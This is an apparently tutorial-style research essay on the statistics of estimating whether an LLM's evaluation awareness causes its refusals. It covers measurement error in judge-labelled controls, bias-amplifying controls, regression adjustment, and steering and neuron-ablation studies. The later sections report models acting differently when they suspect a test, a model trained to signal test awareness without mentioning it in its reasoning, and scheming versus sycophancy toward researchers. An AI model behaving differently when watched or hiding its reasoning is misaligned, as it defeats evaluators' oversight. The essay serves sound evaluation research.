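Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Temperature causes both, and their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left it at 0.33 (p < 0.001). In 10,000 repetitions, the association was significant 92% of the time after controlling for the ratings.

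More data make such errors more common. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but the leftover bias stays the same, so eventually any bias becomes statistically significant. Suppose a feature has no effect on refusal, blatancy affects both the feature and refusal with a standardised coefficient of 0.3, and the rating of blatancy has a reliability of 0.8. The leftover bias is then 0.019. A test at the 5% level would give a false positive 9% of the time with 1,000 prompts, 49% of the time with 10,000 and almost always with 100,000.

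Westfall and Yarkoni also find that the false-positive rate is usually highest at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. In their calculations, the variable of interest is noisy too. If both measures are very unreliable, the analysis has little power to detect anything, including a spurious effect. A small p-value is therefore weak evidence that the controls were good enough, and a sensitivity analysis is more useful.

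### Controls labelled by a language model

Evaluators often have a language model label thousands of prompts. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) points out that such labels can bias a regression even when they are more than 90% accurate.

In the first section's 1,000 rollouts, controlling for true blatancy gave an effect of 20 percentage points, against a raw difference of 44. If a judge labels blatancy correctly 90% of the time for both kinds of prompt, controlling for its label instead gives 31 points, so nearly half the bias remains. The label's correlation with the truth is only 0.8, and its reliability is the square of that, 0.64.

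If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, a calculation can undo the damage. The judge calls prompts blatant 48 points more often when the feature is high, and refusals are 41.6 points more common among the prompts it calls blatant. A label that is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time shrinks both differences by a factor of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 gives the true differences, 0.60 and 0.52. Since F and D are each split evenly, the coefficient of F is

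(0.44 − 0.60 × 0.52) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.20.

*Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates* (Dias, Motta and Aono, 2025) derives a correction of this kind from the error probabilities and the true share of each category.

The calculation for the 1,000 rollouts assumes that, among prompts with the same true blatancy, the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the feature and to refusal. This assumption may fail if the judge sees the model's answer, because a refusal may make the request look more harmful. Comparing the judge's labels with human labels is safer. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning (DSL), that combine the judge's labels for the whole dataset with human labels for a smaller sample. To estimate an average, for example, the evaluator takes the judge's average over all the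 prompts and adds the average of the human label minus the judge's label in a random sample. For a regression, a similar correction applies to the equations that determine the coefficients.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) tests DSL on data from three earlier studies. The choice of labelling model changed the regression coefficients unpredictably and reversed a coefficient's sign in one study. DSL removed the bias in all three, but small samples of human labels produced wide confidence intervals. Evaluators also need to check which variables their software corrects, because the R package ipd, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), corrects errors in the outcome, which does not help when the judge has labelled a control.

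Human labels can't correct a bad definition. In simulations, *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) shows that an incomplete codebook (the instructions that define each label) causes bias that remains even as the model's labelling error approaches zero. If the instructions for "blatant" don't cover politely worded requests for something dangerous, the human labellers and the judge will both miss them.

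Several imperfect judges can sometimes replace human labels. If three judges make independent errors, the correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with the truth. If each pair correlates at 0.64, each judge has a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, which corresponds to the 90% accuracy above. The method in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* also needs at least three labels. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) instead generates several measures from random splits of the data and uses them as instruments.

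Language models used as judges may make the same mistakes. If shared errors raised the correlations between the judges to 0.8, the calculation would put each judge's accuracy at 95% when it was really 90%, and the correction would be too small. Asking one judge the same question repeatedly averages out its random variation but leaves its consistent mistakes.

Unlike random error in a control, random error in a continuous outcome widens the confidence interval without biasing the slope. Error related to the treatment does bias it. Suppose half the rollouts are steered, and a judge scores the firmness of refusal 0.03 too high in the steered rollouts and 0.03 too low in the rest. The judge's average error is zero, but the estimated effect is 0.06 too high. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives this result for studies that replace human responses with a model's.

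### Controls that amplify bias

A control can make the estimate worse even when it is measured without error and precedes the treatment. This happens when the control affects the treatment but does not otherwise affect the outcome, and an unrecorded confounder remains.

Suppose an evaluator assigns prompt templates at random. The template T strongly shifts the evaluation-awareness feature but has no other influence on refusal. The danger of the topic, U, affects both the feature and refusal, and nobody has recorded it:

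F = 0.8T + 0.3U + e₁

Y = βF + 0.5U + e₂.

T and U are independent, and T, U and F each have variance 1. Regressing Y on F alone gives β plus a bias of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Adding T to the regression raises the bias to

0.15 / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.42.

Pearl (2012) derives this formula in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*. The template accounts for 0.64 of the feature's variance and the topic for 0.09. Controlling for the template leaves a variance of 0.36, of which the topic accounts for a quarter. Among prompts with the same template, a one-unit difference in F goes with a difference of 0.3 / 0.36 = 0.83 in U, compared with 0.3 among all prompts. Multiplying 0.83 by U's effect of 0.5 gives the larger bias.

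An evaluator who uses only one template to keep the prompts uniform creates the same problem. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* makes this point about epidemiological studies that exclude people who could not have been exposed.

In the larger graph in the section on confounders, the template was a useful control because the benchmark determined both the template and how blatant the prompt was. Here, the template is assigned at random, so it no longer depends on the benchmark and can serve as an instrument. Using it as an instrument removes the bias, whereas controlling for it nearly triples the bias.

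Controlling for a variable known to be a valid instrument can also reveal hidden confounding. Pearl notes that if the estimate changes, this suggests that a confounder remains. No change suggests that none remains, though filtering the data could still have biased the estimate.

Few real variables affect only the treatment. Suppose the template also changes refusal directly by d. Leaving the template out gives a bias of 0.15 + 0.8d, while including it still gives 0.42, so including it helps only if d is above 0.33. This threshold depends on how well the control predicts the treatment. Including a control with an effect of 0.3 on the treatment multiplies the remaining bias by 1.1, but including one with an effect of 0.95 multiplies it by about 10. An effect that large is plausible for model internals, where a template or system prompt could account for most of the variation in a feature.

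Controlling for a genuine confounder can also increase the total bias if the confounder's bias had been offsetting another. Suppose longer prompts raise the feature by 0.4 but lower refusal by 0.3, which gives a bias of −0.12. Adding the topic's bias of +0.15 makes the total 0.03. Controlling for length removes the −0.12 and amplifies the remaining 0.15 to 0.15 / (1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.18. Steiner and Kim show that controlling for a noisy measure of a confounder can reduce the total bias more than an accurate one would, because it removes less of the offsetting bias and amplifies the remaining bias less.

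These results qualify VanderWeele and Shpitser's rule of controlling for every pre-treatment cause of the treatment or the outcome. Under that rule, the template would be a control. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* warns against adjusting for instruments but notes that they are hard to tell from confounders. Pearl recommends choosing controls for their importance to the outcome rather than for how well they predict the treatment. This is a sensible default, but a strong cause of the treatment still belongs in the regression if it also has a substantial effect on the outcome. The formulas apply to linear models. In nonlinear models, controlling for an instrument can reduce bias or create it where there was none.

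### Controls that improve precision

If no confounding remains, a control that affects only the treatment causes no bias but still costs precision. A control that affects only the outcome improves it. Both follow from the approximate standard error of a regression coefficient:

(SD of the outcome left after controls) / (√n × SD of the treatment left after controls).

In a randomised test of steering, question difficulty is a good variable to control for. Steering can't change it, and random assignment makes it unrelated to steering on average. If difficulty explains half the variance in scores, controlling for it multiplies the standard error by √0.5 ≈ 0.71, the same reduction as doubling the number of questions would give.

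In the online textbook chapter *Controls*, simulations with 10,000 cases show that controlling for a cause of the outcome reduced the standard error from about 0.02 to 0.01, while controlling for a cause of the treatment increased it from about 0.01 to 0.02. The estimates barely changed.

### Freedman's objection and Lin's reply

The statistician David Freedman objected that randomisation does not justify the regression model behind this adjustment. Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, starts from a model by Jerzy Neyman in which each case has fixed potential outcomes and only the assignment is random. The usual regression assumes that the treatment adds the same amount in every case and that the control has a linear effect. If the treatment effect varies, three problems can follow:

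- The estimate has a bias of order 1/n, which shrinks faster than the standard error.
- The usual formula for the standard error can be wrong however large the sample is. In a three-arm example, the true variance of the difference between two arms is 6/n. The formula gives 8/n, or 5/n if outcomes in the third arm vary less.
- Adjustment can make the estimate less precise.

Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, accepts Freedman's framework but shows that in large samples these problems are minor or easy to fix. The solution is to centre each control by subtracting its overall average, then add the product of the treatment and the centred control to the regression, which fits a separate slope in each arm. Adjustment then can't reduce precision in large samples, even if the true relationship isn't linear. The Huber–White "sandwich" standard error, which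 doesn't assume that the regression model is correct, gives confidence intervals that are valid or slightly wider than necessary.

Lin explains the need for separate slopes with an example. Suppose the control's slope is 10 in arm A and 2 in arm B, and A has nine times as many cases. If chance leaves A's average on the control 1 unit below the overall average, B's must be 9 units above it. The right correction adds 10 to A's mean outcome and subtracts 18 from B's, which raises the estimated effect (A minus B) by 28. A regression with one shared slope uses about 9.2 for both arms and raises the estimate by 92. If the arms are the same size, B's average is only 1 unit above the overall average, and the shared slope's errors cancel. Separate slopes then raise the estimate by 10 + 2 = 12, and a shared slope of 6 raises it by 6 + 6 = 12.

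Lin also ran 40,000 simulations of a 1,000-case experiment, under conditions chosen to be bad for adjustment. The table gives the standard deviation of each estimate, so lower is better.

| Share assigned to arm A | No adjustment | One shared slope | Separate slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.093 | 0.171 | 0.081 |
| 60% | 0.049 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| 50% | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.142 | 0.180 | 0.099 |

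Freedman's objection therefore matters little in large samples for a typical evaluation with two arms of equal size. It matters more when an evaluator compares several steering strengths, because a shared slope can reduce precision even if all the arms are the same size. Fitting a separate slope for each arm also solves that problem. If the control is a set of categories, Lin's regression gives the same estimate as the adjustment formula.

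Lin still agrees with Freedman that researchers should report the raw averages first. Unadjusted estimates are easier to understand and give researchers less opportunity to try many sets of controls and report the most convenient result.

### Pairing by question

Model evaluations can run both versions of a model on every question, an option most experiments on people lack. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) treats the average within-question difference as the natural quantity to estimate when two models can answer the same inputs. Pairing the answers this way is equivalent to giving each question its own indicator in the regression. It removes differences in difficulty even if nobody has measured difficulty, and it doesn't require a linear model.

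When two versions of a model answer the same n questions, the variance of the average difference in their scores is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, where σ² is the variance of each version's scores and ρ is the correlation between them across questions. With a standard deviation of 0.4, a correlation of 0.75 and 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points. It would be 1.8 points if each version answered a different set of 1,000 questions.

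Pairing helps only to the extent that questions differ consistently. If a model refused every prompt with probability 0.5, two rollouts on the same prompt would be no more alike than rollouts on different prompts, and pairing would not help. More rollouts per question reduce this sampling noise, but they are not independent evidence about new questions, so an evaluator with ten rollouts on each of 100 questions should average the rollouts for each question before calculating the standard error. Dobriban reports a finding by Bowyer and colleagues that the usual normal-approximation intervals can be inaccurate with 100 or fewer data points.

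### Collinearity and too many controls

Collinearity means that one predictor in a regression is nearly a linear combination of the others. Suppose an evaluator wants to separate the effect of an evaluation-awareness feature from that of a harmfulness feature, and the two features have a correlation of 0.95 across prompts. Controlling for the harmfulness feature leaves 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the variance in evaluation awareness. For a given amount of unexplained variation in refusal, the standard error is 3.2 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated features, so the evaluator needs about ten times as many prompts for the same precision.

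The large standard error correctly reflects how few prompts show one feature without the other. Dropping harmfulness from the regression would narrow the interval, but the estimate would be biased if harmfulness is a confounder. It is better to write prompts that separate the two features, such as harmful requests in casual conversation and harmless ones in benchmark format. Collinearity among the controls alone is usually not a problem, because the evaluator doesn't need to know their separate effects.

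Adding many weak controls also reduces precision. With 100 prompts and a randomly assigned treatment, adding 50 irrelevant controls raises the standard error by about 44%. With 99 controls, the regression can usually fit the data perfectly and can't estimate the treatment effect at all. Lin's results assume that each arm has many more cases than there are controls.

This problem arises easily with language models, because an evaluator can describe each prompt with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its content. Since the prompt largely determines the internal feature, controlling for a detailed embedding would leave little variation from which to estimate an effect, and would amplify any bias from causes of refusal that the embedding missed. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* similarly warns that adjusting for many confounders in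 brain data may remove the signal of interest entirely. Controlling for model family can cause the same problem when comparing training runs. It is usually better to control for a few variables, chosen from a causal graph before anyone sees the estimate, than for every variable on record.

### Effects on bias and precision

The table sorts controls by how they change the bias and precision of the total effect estimate. It also includes causes of a mediator and effects of the outcome, two kinds that Cinelli and colleagues distinguish.

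| Kind of control | Example | Effect on bias | Effect on precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Blatancy of the prompt | Removes its own bias, but may amplify what remains | Better if it mainly predicts the outcome, worse if it mainly predicts the treatment |
| Noisy measure of a confounder | Judge's rating of blatancy | Usually removes only part | As for a confounder, but weaker |
| Cause of the treatment only | Randomly assigned template | None without confounding; otherwise amplifies it in linear models | Worse |
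| Cause of the outcome only | Question difficulty | None | Better |
| Cause of a mediator, unrelated to the treatment | Wording that prompts VEA without changing the feature | None | Better |
| Mediator | VEA in the reasoning | Removes part of the effect | Not comparable, because the coefficient measures something else |
| Collider affected by the treatment | VEA after a cut in the reasoning | Creates bias | Any gain is around a biased estimate |
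| Collider that precedes the treatment | Judge's rating of how suspicious a prompt looks | Creates bias, usually small | Either way |
| Effect of the treatment with no other link to the outcome | Second, noisier reading of the same feature | None | Worse |
| Effect of the outcome | Whether the user rephrases a refused request | Creates bias unless the true effect is zero | Any gain is around a biased estimate |

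## Changing an internal feature instead of regressing on it

An adjusted estimate depends on which confounders the evaluator includes and how accurately the evaluator measures them. With a language model, the evaluator can avoid relying on either by changing the feature inside the model and rerunning the same prompts.

In the refusal example, setting the feature F removes the arrow into it from blatancy, so the difference between the arms would give the total effect of 20 percentage points without controlling for any variables. Setting F also removes the arrows from confounders that nobody has recorded or thought of.

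This experiment shows how refusals change when somebody changes certain numbers in the model. It doesn't show that recognising a test is the reason, because "evaluation awareness" is only the evaluator's name for those numbers. Changing them may also make refusals more or less likely in some other way.

Steering is in effect an instrument for evaluation awareness, so it must affect the outcome only through that awareness. This requirement is again the doubtful one, because the steering vector may also change other features. Suppose the vector has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 with a direction that controls refusal. Subtracting 0.6 times the vector moves the activations 0.6 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.2 units away from refusal. If each unit lowers the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, steering lowers it by 6 points even if recognising a test has no effect on refusal.

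Feng and colleagues cite work by Yuxiao Li and others in which steering vectors for various unrelated properties changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, because the vectors overlapped with a refusal direction.

### Building a direction and steering with it

One common procedure comes from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2026). Feng and colleagues repeated it on QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 64 layers, to compare it with their own method.

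They built the vector as Heidari and colleagues did, from the average difference between sixteen pairs of test and ordinary prompts. They took this difference at each layer in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Unlike Heidari and colleagues, they did not rescale the vector, so subtracting it once moves the activations by the average difference between the two kinds of prompt.

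They then chose which layers to steer by checking how well each layer's vector separated testing from deployment, using a question set from the Situational Awareness Dataset that asks which of the two a text comes from. The best layer reached an AUROC of 0.846. They steered six layers, because steering all 64 made the model incoherent.

The last choice was how much of the vector to subtract. In a pilot on eight prompts, the model's reasoning stayed coherent when the researchers subtracted 0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 times the vector, but not 2.4 times. They settled on 0.6 before the full runs and subtracted that amount at every token of the prompt and the response.

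| Benchmark | Measure | Unsteered | Steered away from evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Refusal | 31.0% | 23.1% |
| AgentHarm | VEA | 14.0% | 11.0% |
| SorryBench | Refusal | 59.4% | 51.7% |
| SorryBench | VEA | 9.2% | 3.5% |

AgentHarm consists of harmful tasks that require tools, while SorryBench consists of harmful chat requests. On AgentHarm, refusals fell by 7.9 points but VEA fell by only 3.0. Even if every lost mention of a test had turned a refusal into compliance, the drop in VEA would explain less than half of the fall in refusals. The rest must come from awareness that the model did not put into words, or from a direct effect of the vector on refusal.

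Subtracting a vector shifts every activation by the same amount, so prompts that differed in the feature still differ by as much as before. Ablation instead sets the feature to a fixed value, such as zero or its average, which is closer to the operation do(F = f). The prompt doesn't confound either comparison, but they measure different effects. Ablation changes the activations most on prompts where the feature was far from the fixed value.

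Confounding can return when the evaluator builds the vector. If the test prompts are also more harmful or more formal than the ordinary ones, the average difference between the two sets includes harmfulness or formality. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell test transcripts from ordinary ones, and Gemma 2 9B scored an AUROC of 0.676. Its score fell to 0.508 when they used prompts that crossed format with purpose, so that a benchmark format no longer indicated a test. They also cite Devbunova's finding that probes trained to separate benchmark questions from chats mostly track the format of the prompt, which suggests that a vector built from such data would largely steer format.

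### Random directions, strength and capability

Pushing the activations far enough in any direction changes what a model writes. The evaluator therefore needs to repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length at the same layers. With 19 random vectors, a real vector that was no different from them would have a 1 in 20 chance of changing the refusal rate the most. With fewer random vectors, the comparison can't reach the usual 5% significance level.

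Random vectors test for general disturbance, but they are a poor test for overlap with refusal. QwQ-32B's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so a random vector's absolute cosine with any fixed direction averages only about 0.011. In the earlier example, a random vector would move the activations about 0.07 units along the refusal direction, compared with 1.2 units for the real vector. A vector that overlaps with refusal will therefore easily have a larger effect than the random ones. To test for overlap, the evaluator can remove the vector's component along the refusal direction and steer with the rest.

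The evaluator should also try several steering strengths. Weak steering may show no effect because it barely changed the model, and strong steering may show a large effect because it broke the model. Nayan and colleagues steered single layers of three models and found almost no effect on how well they recognised tests (the AUROC changed by at most 0.017). Steering three layers of Llama-3.1-8B together lowered the AUROC by up to 0.123 and changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points in either direction, while matched random vectors reproduced neither effect. They conclude that steering must cover several layers to have a causal effect. However, the two experiments used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

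Capability checks show whether the model still works after steering. This matters for measuring refusal because judges differ in how they count broken answers. The SorryBench judge that Feng and colleagues used counts any answer that doesn't fulfil the request as a refusal, including irrelevant text, so damage to the model would tend to raise the refusal rate. Their AgentHarm judge counts only actual refusal messages, so damage would tend to lower it. Steering lowered refusals on both benchmarks, so damage is unlikely to explain the whole result.

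### A model with a known answer

For most models, nobody knows how behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in ordinary use, so researchers have nothing to check a steering result against. Hua and colleagues therefore trained a model with a known difference. They continued its pretraining on two sets of documents. One set described the model as using Python type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a variable holds) during tests but not in deployment. The other described it as able to recognise that a particular cue always means a test. They then used expert iteration, which trains a model on its own most suitable answers, to reinforce its use of type hints in tests.

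The trained model wrote type hints more often in tests than in deployment. Steering made it behave in tests as it would in deployment. The steering vector came from the model before this training, so it could not reflect the link this training created between tests and type hints.

Type hints also have nothing to do with harm, so overlap with a refusal direction can't explain the result. But the vector might point from formal test prompts towards casual conversation, which could make any model write fewer type hints. Researchers can check this by steering the original model, which has no reason to code differently in tests. The experiment shows that this kind of steering can recover deployment behaviour when researchers have trained the model to behave differently in tests. A difference that arises in ordinary training may involve other parts of the model.

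In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model that doesn't depend on a special cue. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add § to its answer whenever it takes a prompt for a test, and never to mention the test in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, § appeared in 5.0% of answers under a neutral system prompt and in 94.3% when the system prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation.

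They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations, using ten linear probes, including the direction from the sixteen prompt pairs, and two other kinds of method. None consistently did better than chance. A direction can therefore be useful for steering without identifying which individual prompts a model classifies as tests.

The label also has limits. On 14.0% of HarmBench prompts, the original Qwen model wrote that the user might be evaluating it, but the trained model produced the sign on only 5.0%. On MMLU, which consists of exam-style questions, the sign appeared almost every time. The sign may track whether a prompt looks like an exam question better than whether the model suspects a safety test. If so, probes for that suspicion would fail to predict the sign.

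### Opposite effects under the same label

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered three reasoning models by editing their weights. They trained a probe on passages of reasoning that did or did not mention a test. They found the 800 rows of the models' weight matrices most closely aligned with the probe's direction and added a multiple of that direction to each.

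The edits strongly affected what the models wrote. Awareness of a test appeared in 17.7% of QwQ-32B's reasoning on held-out prompts before the edit, 0.8% after an edit away from awareness and 57.9% after an edit towards it. To measure harmful behaviour, Abdelnabi and Salem used 150 pairs of tasks, such as forging an academic transcript, which the model could carry out by calling a tool. In each pair, one task named a real institution and the other an obviously invented one.

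| Model | Institution | Tasks carried out, original model | After edit away from test awareness | After edit towards it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

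In QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek model, harmful actions increased with test awareness. In Qwen3-32B, removing test awareness roughly doubled harmful actions, while adding it made little difference. Abdelnabi and Salem infer that test awareness had been limiting Qwen3-32B's harmful actions.

Other explanations are possible. The edits away from awareness may have done more general damage, because they used coefficients up to five times as large as the edits towards it. The study compared each edited model with the original, not with a model edited along random directions. Steering also had no significant effect on whether the models complied with the study's ordinary harmful requests, as judged by a language model.

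Before any steering, QwQ-32B carried out 16.4% of the tasks when its reasoning mentioned a test and 38.8% when it did not. A regression on those data would suggest that test awareness reduces harmful behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem think the tasks where the model didn't mention a test were less harmful, which would make harmfulness a confounder. The steering experiment on tool use suggested that test awareness increases harmful behaviour in this model, though it used different tasks.

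The QwQ-32B result is also the opposite of what Feng and colleagues found, which was that steering the same model away from evaluation awareness made it refuse less. The vectors may represent different things. The edit towards awareness also raised the share of reasoning that treated the scenario as fictional, from 32.0% to 71.2%. A model has less reason to refuse a request it takes for fiction, but may have more reason to refuse one it suspects is a safety test. Nayan and colleagues likewise found that steering Llama-3.1-8B towards "evaluation" made harmful requests succeed more often. An estimate of "the effect of evaluation awareness" therefore applies only to the vector, model and tasks used to produce it.

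### Finding the neurons behind VEA

Feng and colleagues tried to separate awareness from refusal by working with individual neurons. QwQ-32B has 27,648 neurons in each layer, about 1.77 million in all. Neuron j adds a_j w_j to the residual stream, where the activation a_j changes from token to token and the output vector w_j is fixed.

They ran the model five times on each of the 176 harmful tasks in AgentHarm and had another language model mark every sentence of VEA. In rollouts that contained VEA, they compared each neuron's activation on the tokens of the marked sentences with its activation on the rest of the reasoning:

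d_j = (mean in VEA sentences − mean elsewhere) / standard deviation.

Because both sets of tokens come from the same rollouts, differences between prompts do not affect the comparison. Only 3 of the 147 VEA sentences contained explicit refusal wording, so the method was not simply picking out refusals. Feng and colleagues ranked the neurons by the absolute value of d_j and took the top 1,000 to 30,000.

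They replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average outside VEA sentences, at every token of the prompt and response. This removes the change that accompanies VEA but keeps the neuron's usual contribution, which setting the activation to zero would also remove. As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers.

In the main experiments, which also covered three versions of another model, OLMo 3, replacing 5,000 neurons cut the VEA rate from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%. Replacing random neurons had little effect. Even replacing 30,000 neurons hardly changed QwQ-32B's general ability. Its accuracy went from 66.0% to 67.3% on GPQA (difficult science questions), from 84.0% to 83.9% on a mathematics benchmark and from 86.7% to 86.2% on instruction following. These checks used only 100 questions per benchmark and two runs, so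 they could have missed a loss of a few points.

The intervention may also weaken awareness that the model doesn't put into words. Feng and colleagues built a separate probe to distinguish testing from deployment and applied it to prompts before the model had written anything. Replacing 30,000 neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98 units, but replacing random neurons also lowered it by 1.07 units, so more than half of the fall could be general disturbance. The contrast was much clearer on recorded VEA sentences, where the score fell by 4.09 units with the chosen neurons and 0.48 with random ones.

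### Refusals fall even without VEA

If the neurons affected refusal only through written mentions of a test, replacing them would not change refusal where the model wrote no such mentions. Feng and colleagues checked this on about 400 SorryBench questions in each of three runs. They kept the questions on which QwQ-32B wrote no VEA, either normally or after any of the five interventions on VEA neurons. The refusal rate on these questions was 0.565 without intervention, 0.545 with 30,000 random neurons replaced, and 0.464 with 30,000 VEA neurons replaced.

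These questions only approximate the principal stratum in which VEA would appear in neither arm, and the resulting bias probably makes the effect look smaller. Nearly all the exclusions were due to VEA in the normal rollouts, so in the normal rollouts that remain, the model happened to be less suspicious and perhaps less inclined to refuse. VEA almost disappears after the intervention, so the filter removes few of the suspicious rollouts from that arm.

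The results at other sizes help to separate VEA from refusal:

| Neurons replaced | Change in refusal, VEA neurons | Change in refusal, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.1 points | +0.4 points |
| 5,000 | −3.1 points | −1.7 points |
| 10,000 | −5.5 points | −1.4 points |
| 20,000 | −9.3 points | +0.4 points |
| 30,000 | −10.1 points | −2.0 points |

The last column is derived from two differences that Feng and colleagues report, one between replacing VEA neurons and not intervening, and the other between replacing VEA neurons and replacing random ones. At 5,000 neurons, random replacement produces more than half of the effect seen with VEA neurons, and the evidence for an effect specific to VEA neurons is strong only at 10,000 or more. On AgentHarm, replacing 1,000 neurons reduced VEA substantially, but refusals stayed close to their normal level. An intervention can therefore suppress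 mentions of a test without changing refusals much, and most of the fall in refusals appears only when more neurons are replaced.

### Preserving the refusal component

The next experiment tests whether the neurons also act on refusal directly. For each layer, Feng and colleagues subtracted the average activations on prompts the model usually complied with from the average on prompts it usually refused. They scaled this difference to length one to get the refusal direction r.

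Let o be the normal output of a layer's neurons and Δ the change that the intervention makes to it. The plain intervention produces o + Δ. The modified version removes the part of Δ that lies along r:

new output = o + Δ − (r · Δ) r.

In a two-dimensional example with the refusal direction as the first axis, removing the part of the change along that direction turns (−3, 4) into (0, 4). The neurons then contribute as much along the refusal direction as they would without the intervention, and the rest of the change remains. VEA stayed about as low as under the plain intervention, but refusals partly recovered.

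The output vectors of some VEA neurons point along the refusal direction. Feng and colleagues call a neuron strongly aligned if its alignment ranks in the top 0.1% of its layer. Of the 30,000 VEA neurons, 111 (0.37%) are strongly aligned, compared with 0.09% of random neurons. This small minority may be responsible for much of the overlap.

### Dividing the fall in refusals

Feng and colleagues combined these conditions to divide the fall into three parts. They ran 440 SorryBench questions three times, with no intervention (A), with the plain intervention (B) and with the refusal component preserved (C). The difference between B and C is the part due to the refusal component. They split the difference between A and C into two parts, according to whether the rollout under A contained VEA.

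| Neurons replaced | Total change in refusal | Rollouts with VEA | Rollouts without VEA | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | −3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | −5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | −9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

The percentages are shares of the total change, with 95% intervals in brackets. The model refused about 75 fewer times in 1,320 rollouts with 10,000 neurons replaced. Rollouts with VEA accounted for about 3 of the 75, rollouts without it for about 29, and the refusal component for about 43.

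Feng and colleagues describe the first share, 4–10%, as an upper bound on the effect of the VEA text, because the intervention also weakens unspoken awareness in those rollouts. They describe the second, 39–47%, as an upper bound on the effect of unspoken awareness, because it also includes the effects of any other internal changes.

The second bound is less secure than the first. Rollouts under A and C are separate samples, so the rollouts with VEA under A are partly those in which the model happened to be suspicious. If suspicion also makes refusal more likely, a fresh sample would contain fewer refusals on the same questions and more on the others, even if the intervention did nothing. This inflates the first share and shrinks the second by the same amount. VEA occurred in 108 of the 1,320 rollouts under A, and if these refused only 3 points more often than others on the same question,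 that difference alone would produce the 3 refusals in the first share. The conclusion that the text matters little still holds, since its share was already small, but the effect of unspoken awareness could be somewhat larger than 39–47%.

The third share, 48–57%, is an estimate rather than a bound, and it depends on several assumptions. One is that a single direction in each layer captures refusal. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such directions miss some of what controls it, and any refusal effect outside them would be counted in the second share. Using one layer's direction in every layer gave 35% with 10,000 neurons replaced and 55% with 20,000. Another is that the parts' effects add up. Comparing B with C measures the refusal component's effect after the other changes have been made, and that effect might differ if the component were the only thing changed. A fourth condition that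 changed only the component along r would test this.

It is also unclear whether the refusal component is separate from evaluation awareness. If recognising a test makes a model refuse, some part of the model must turn that recognition into refusal. Neurons that respond to a suspected test and push towards refusal would do this. Their refusal component would then be part of how awareness causes refusal, even though the split separates it from awareness.

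To find out whether these neurons respond to signs of a test or to harm, an evaluator could measure the component on equally harmful prompts that differ only in how much they look like tests. If it were larger on the test-like prompts, some of the third share would be due to awareness. If it didn't change, the neurons would probably be responding to harm. The results show that, at least in QwQ-32B, these neurons affect refusal through more than the written mentions of a test, but not how much of that effect depends on the model recognising a test.

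### Different features, same effect

A vector's name can also mislead when features with different names have the same effect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two explanations for why models behave differently when observed: scheming, in which a model hides its goals to avoid modification, and sycophancy, in which it does what it expects researchers to want.

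They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. For GPT-OSS-20B, they selected one group of features active on prompts about evaluators' expectations, audiences and ratings, and another active on prompts about getting caught, protecting goals and the effects of training. They then steered with the top ten features in each group.

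To measure evaluation awareness, Baek and colleagues told the model to use Python type hints if it suspected it was being tested and to leave them out otherwise. Half of the 100 prompts were in the technical style of an AI researcher and half in an ordinary user's style. Steering with sycophancy features improved the model's ability to tell the two styles apart by about as much as steering with scheming features. They excluded results where the model wrote invalid code in more than 10% of cases.

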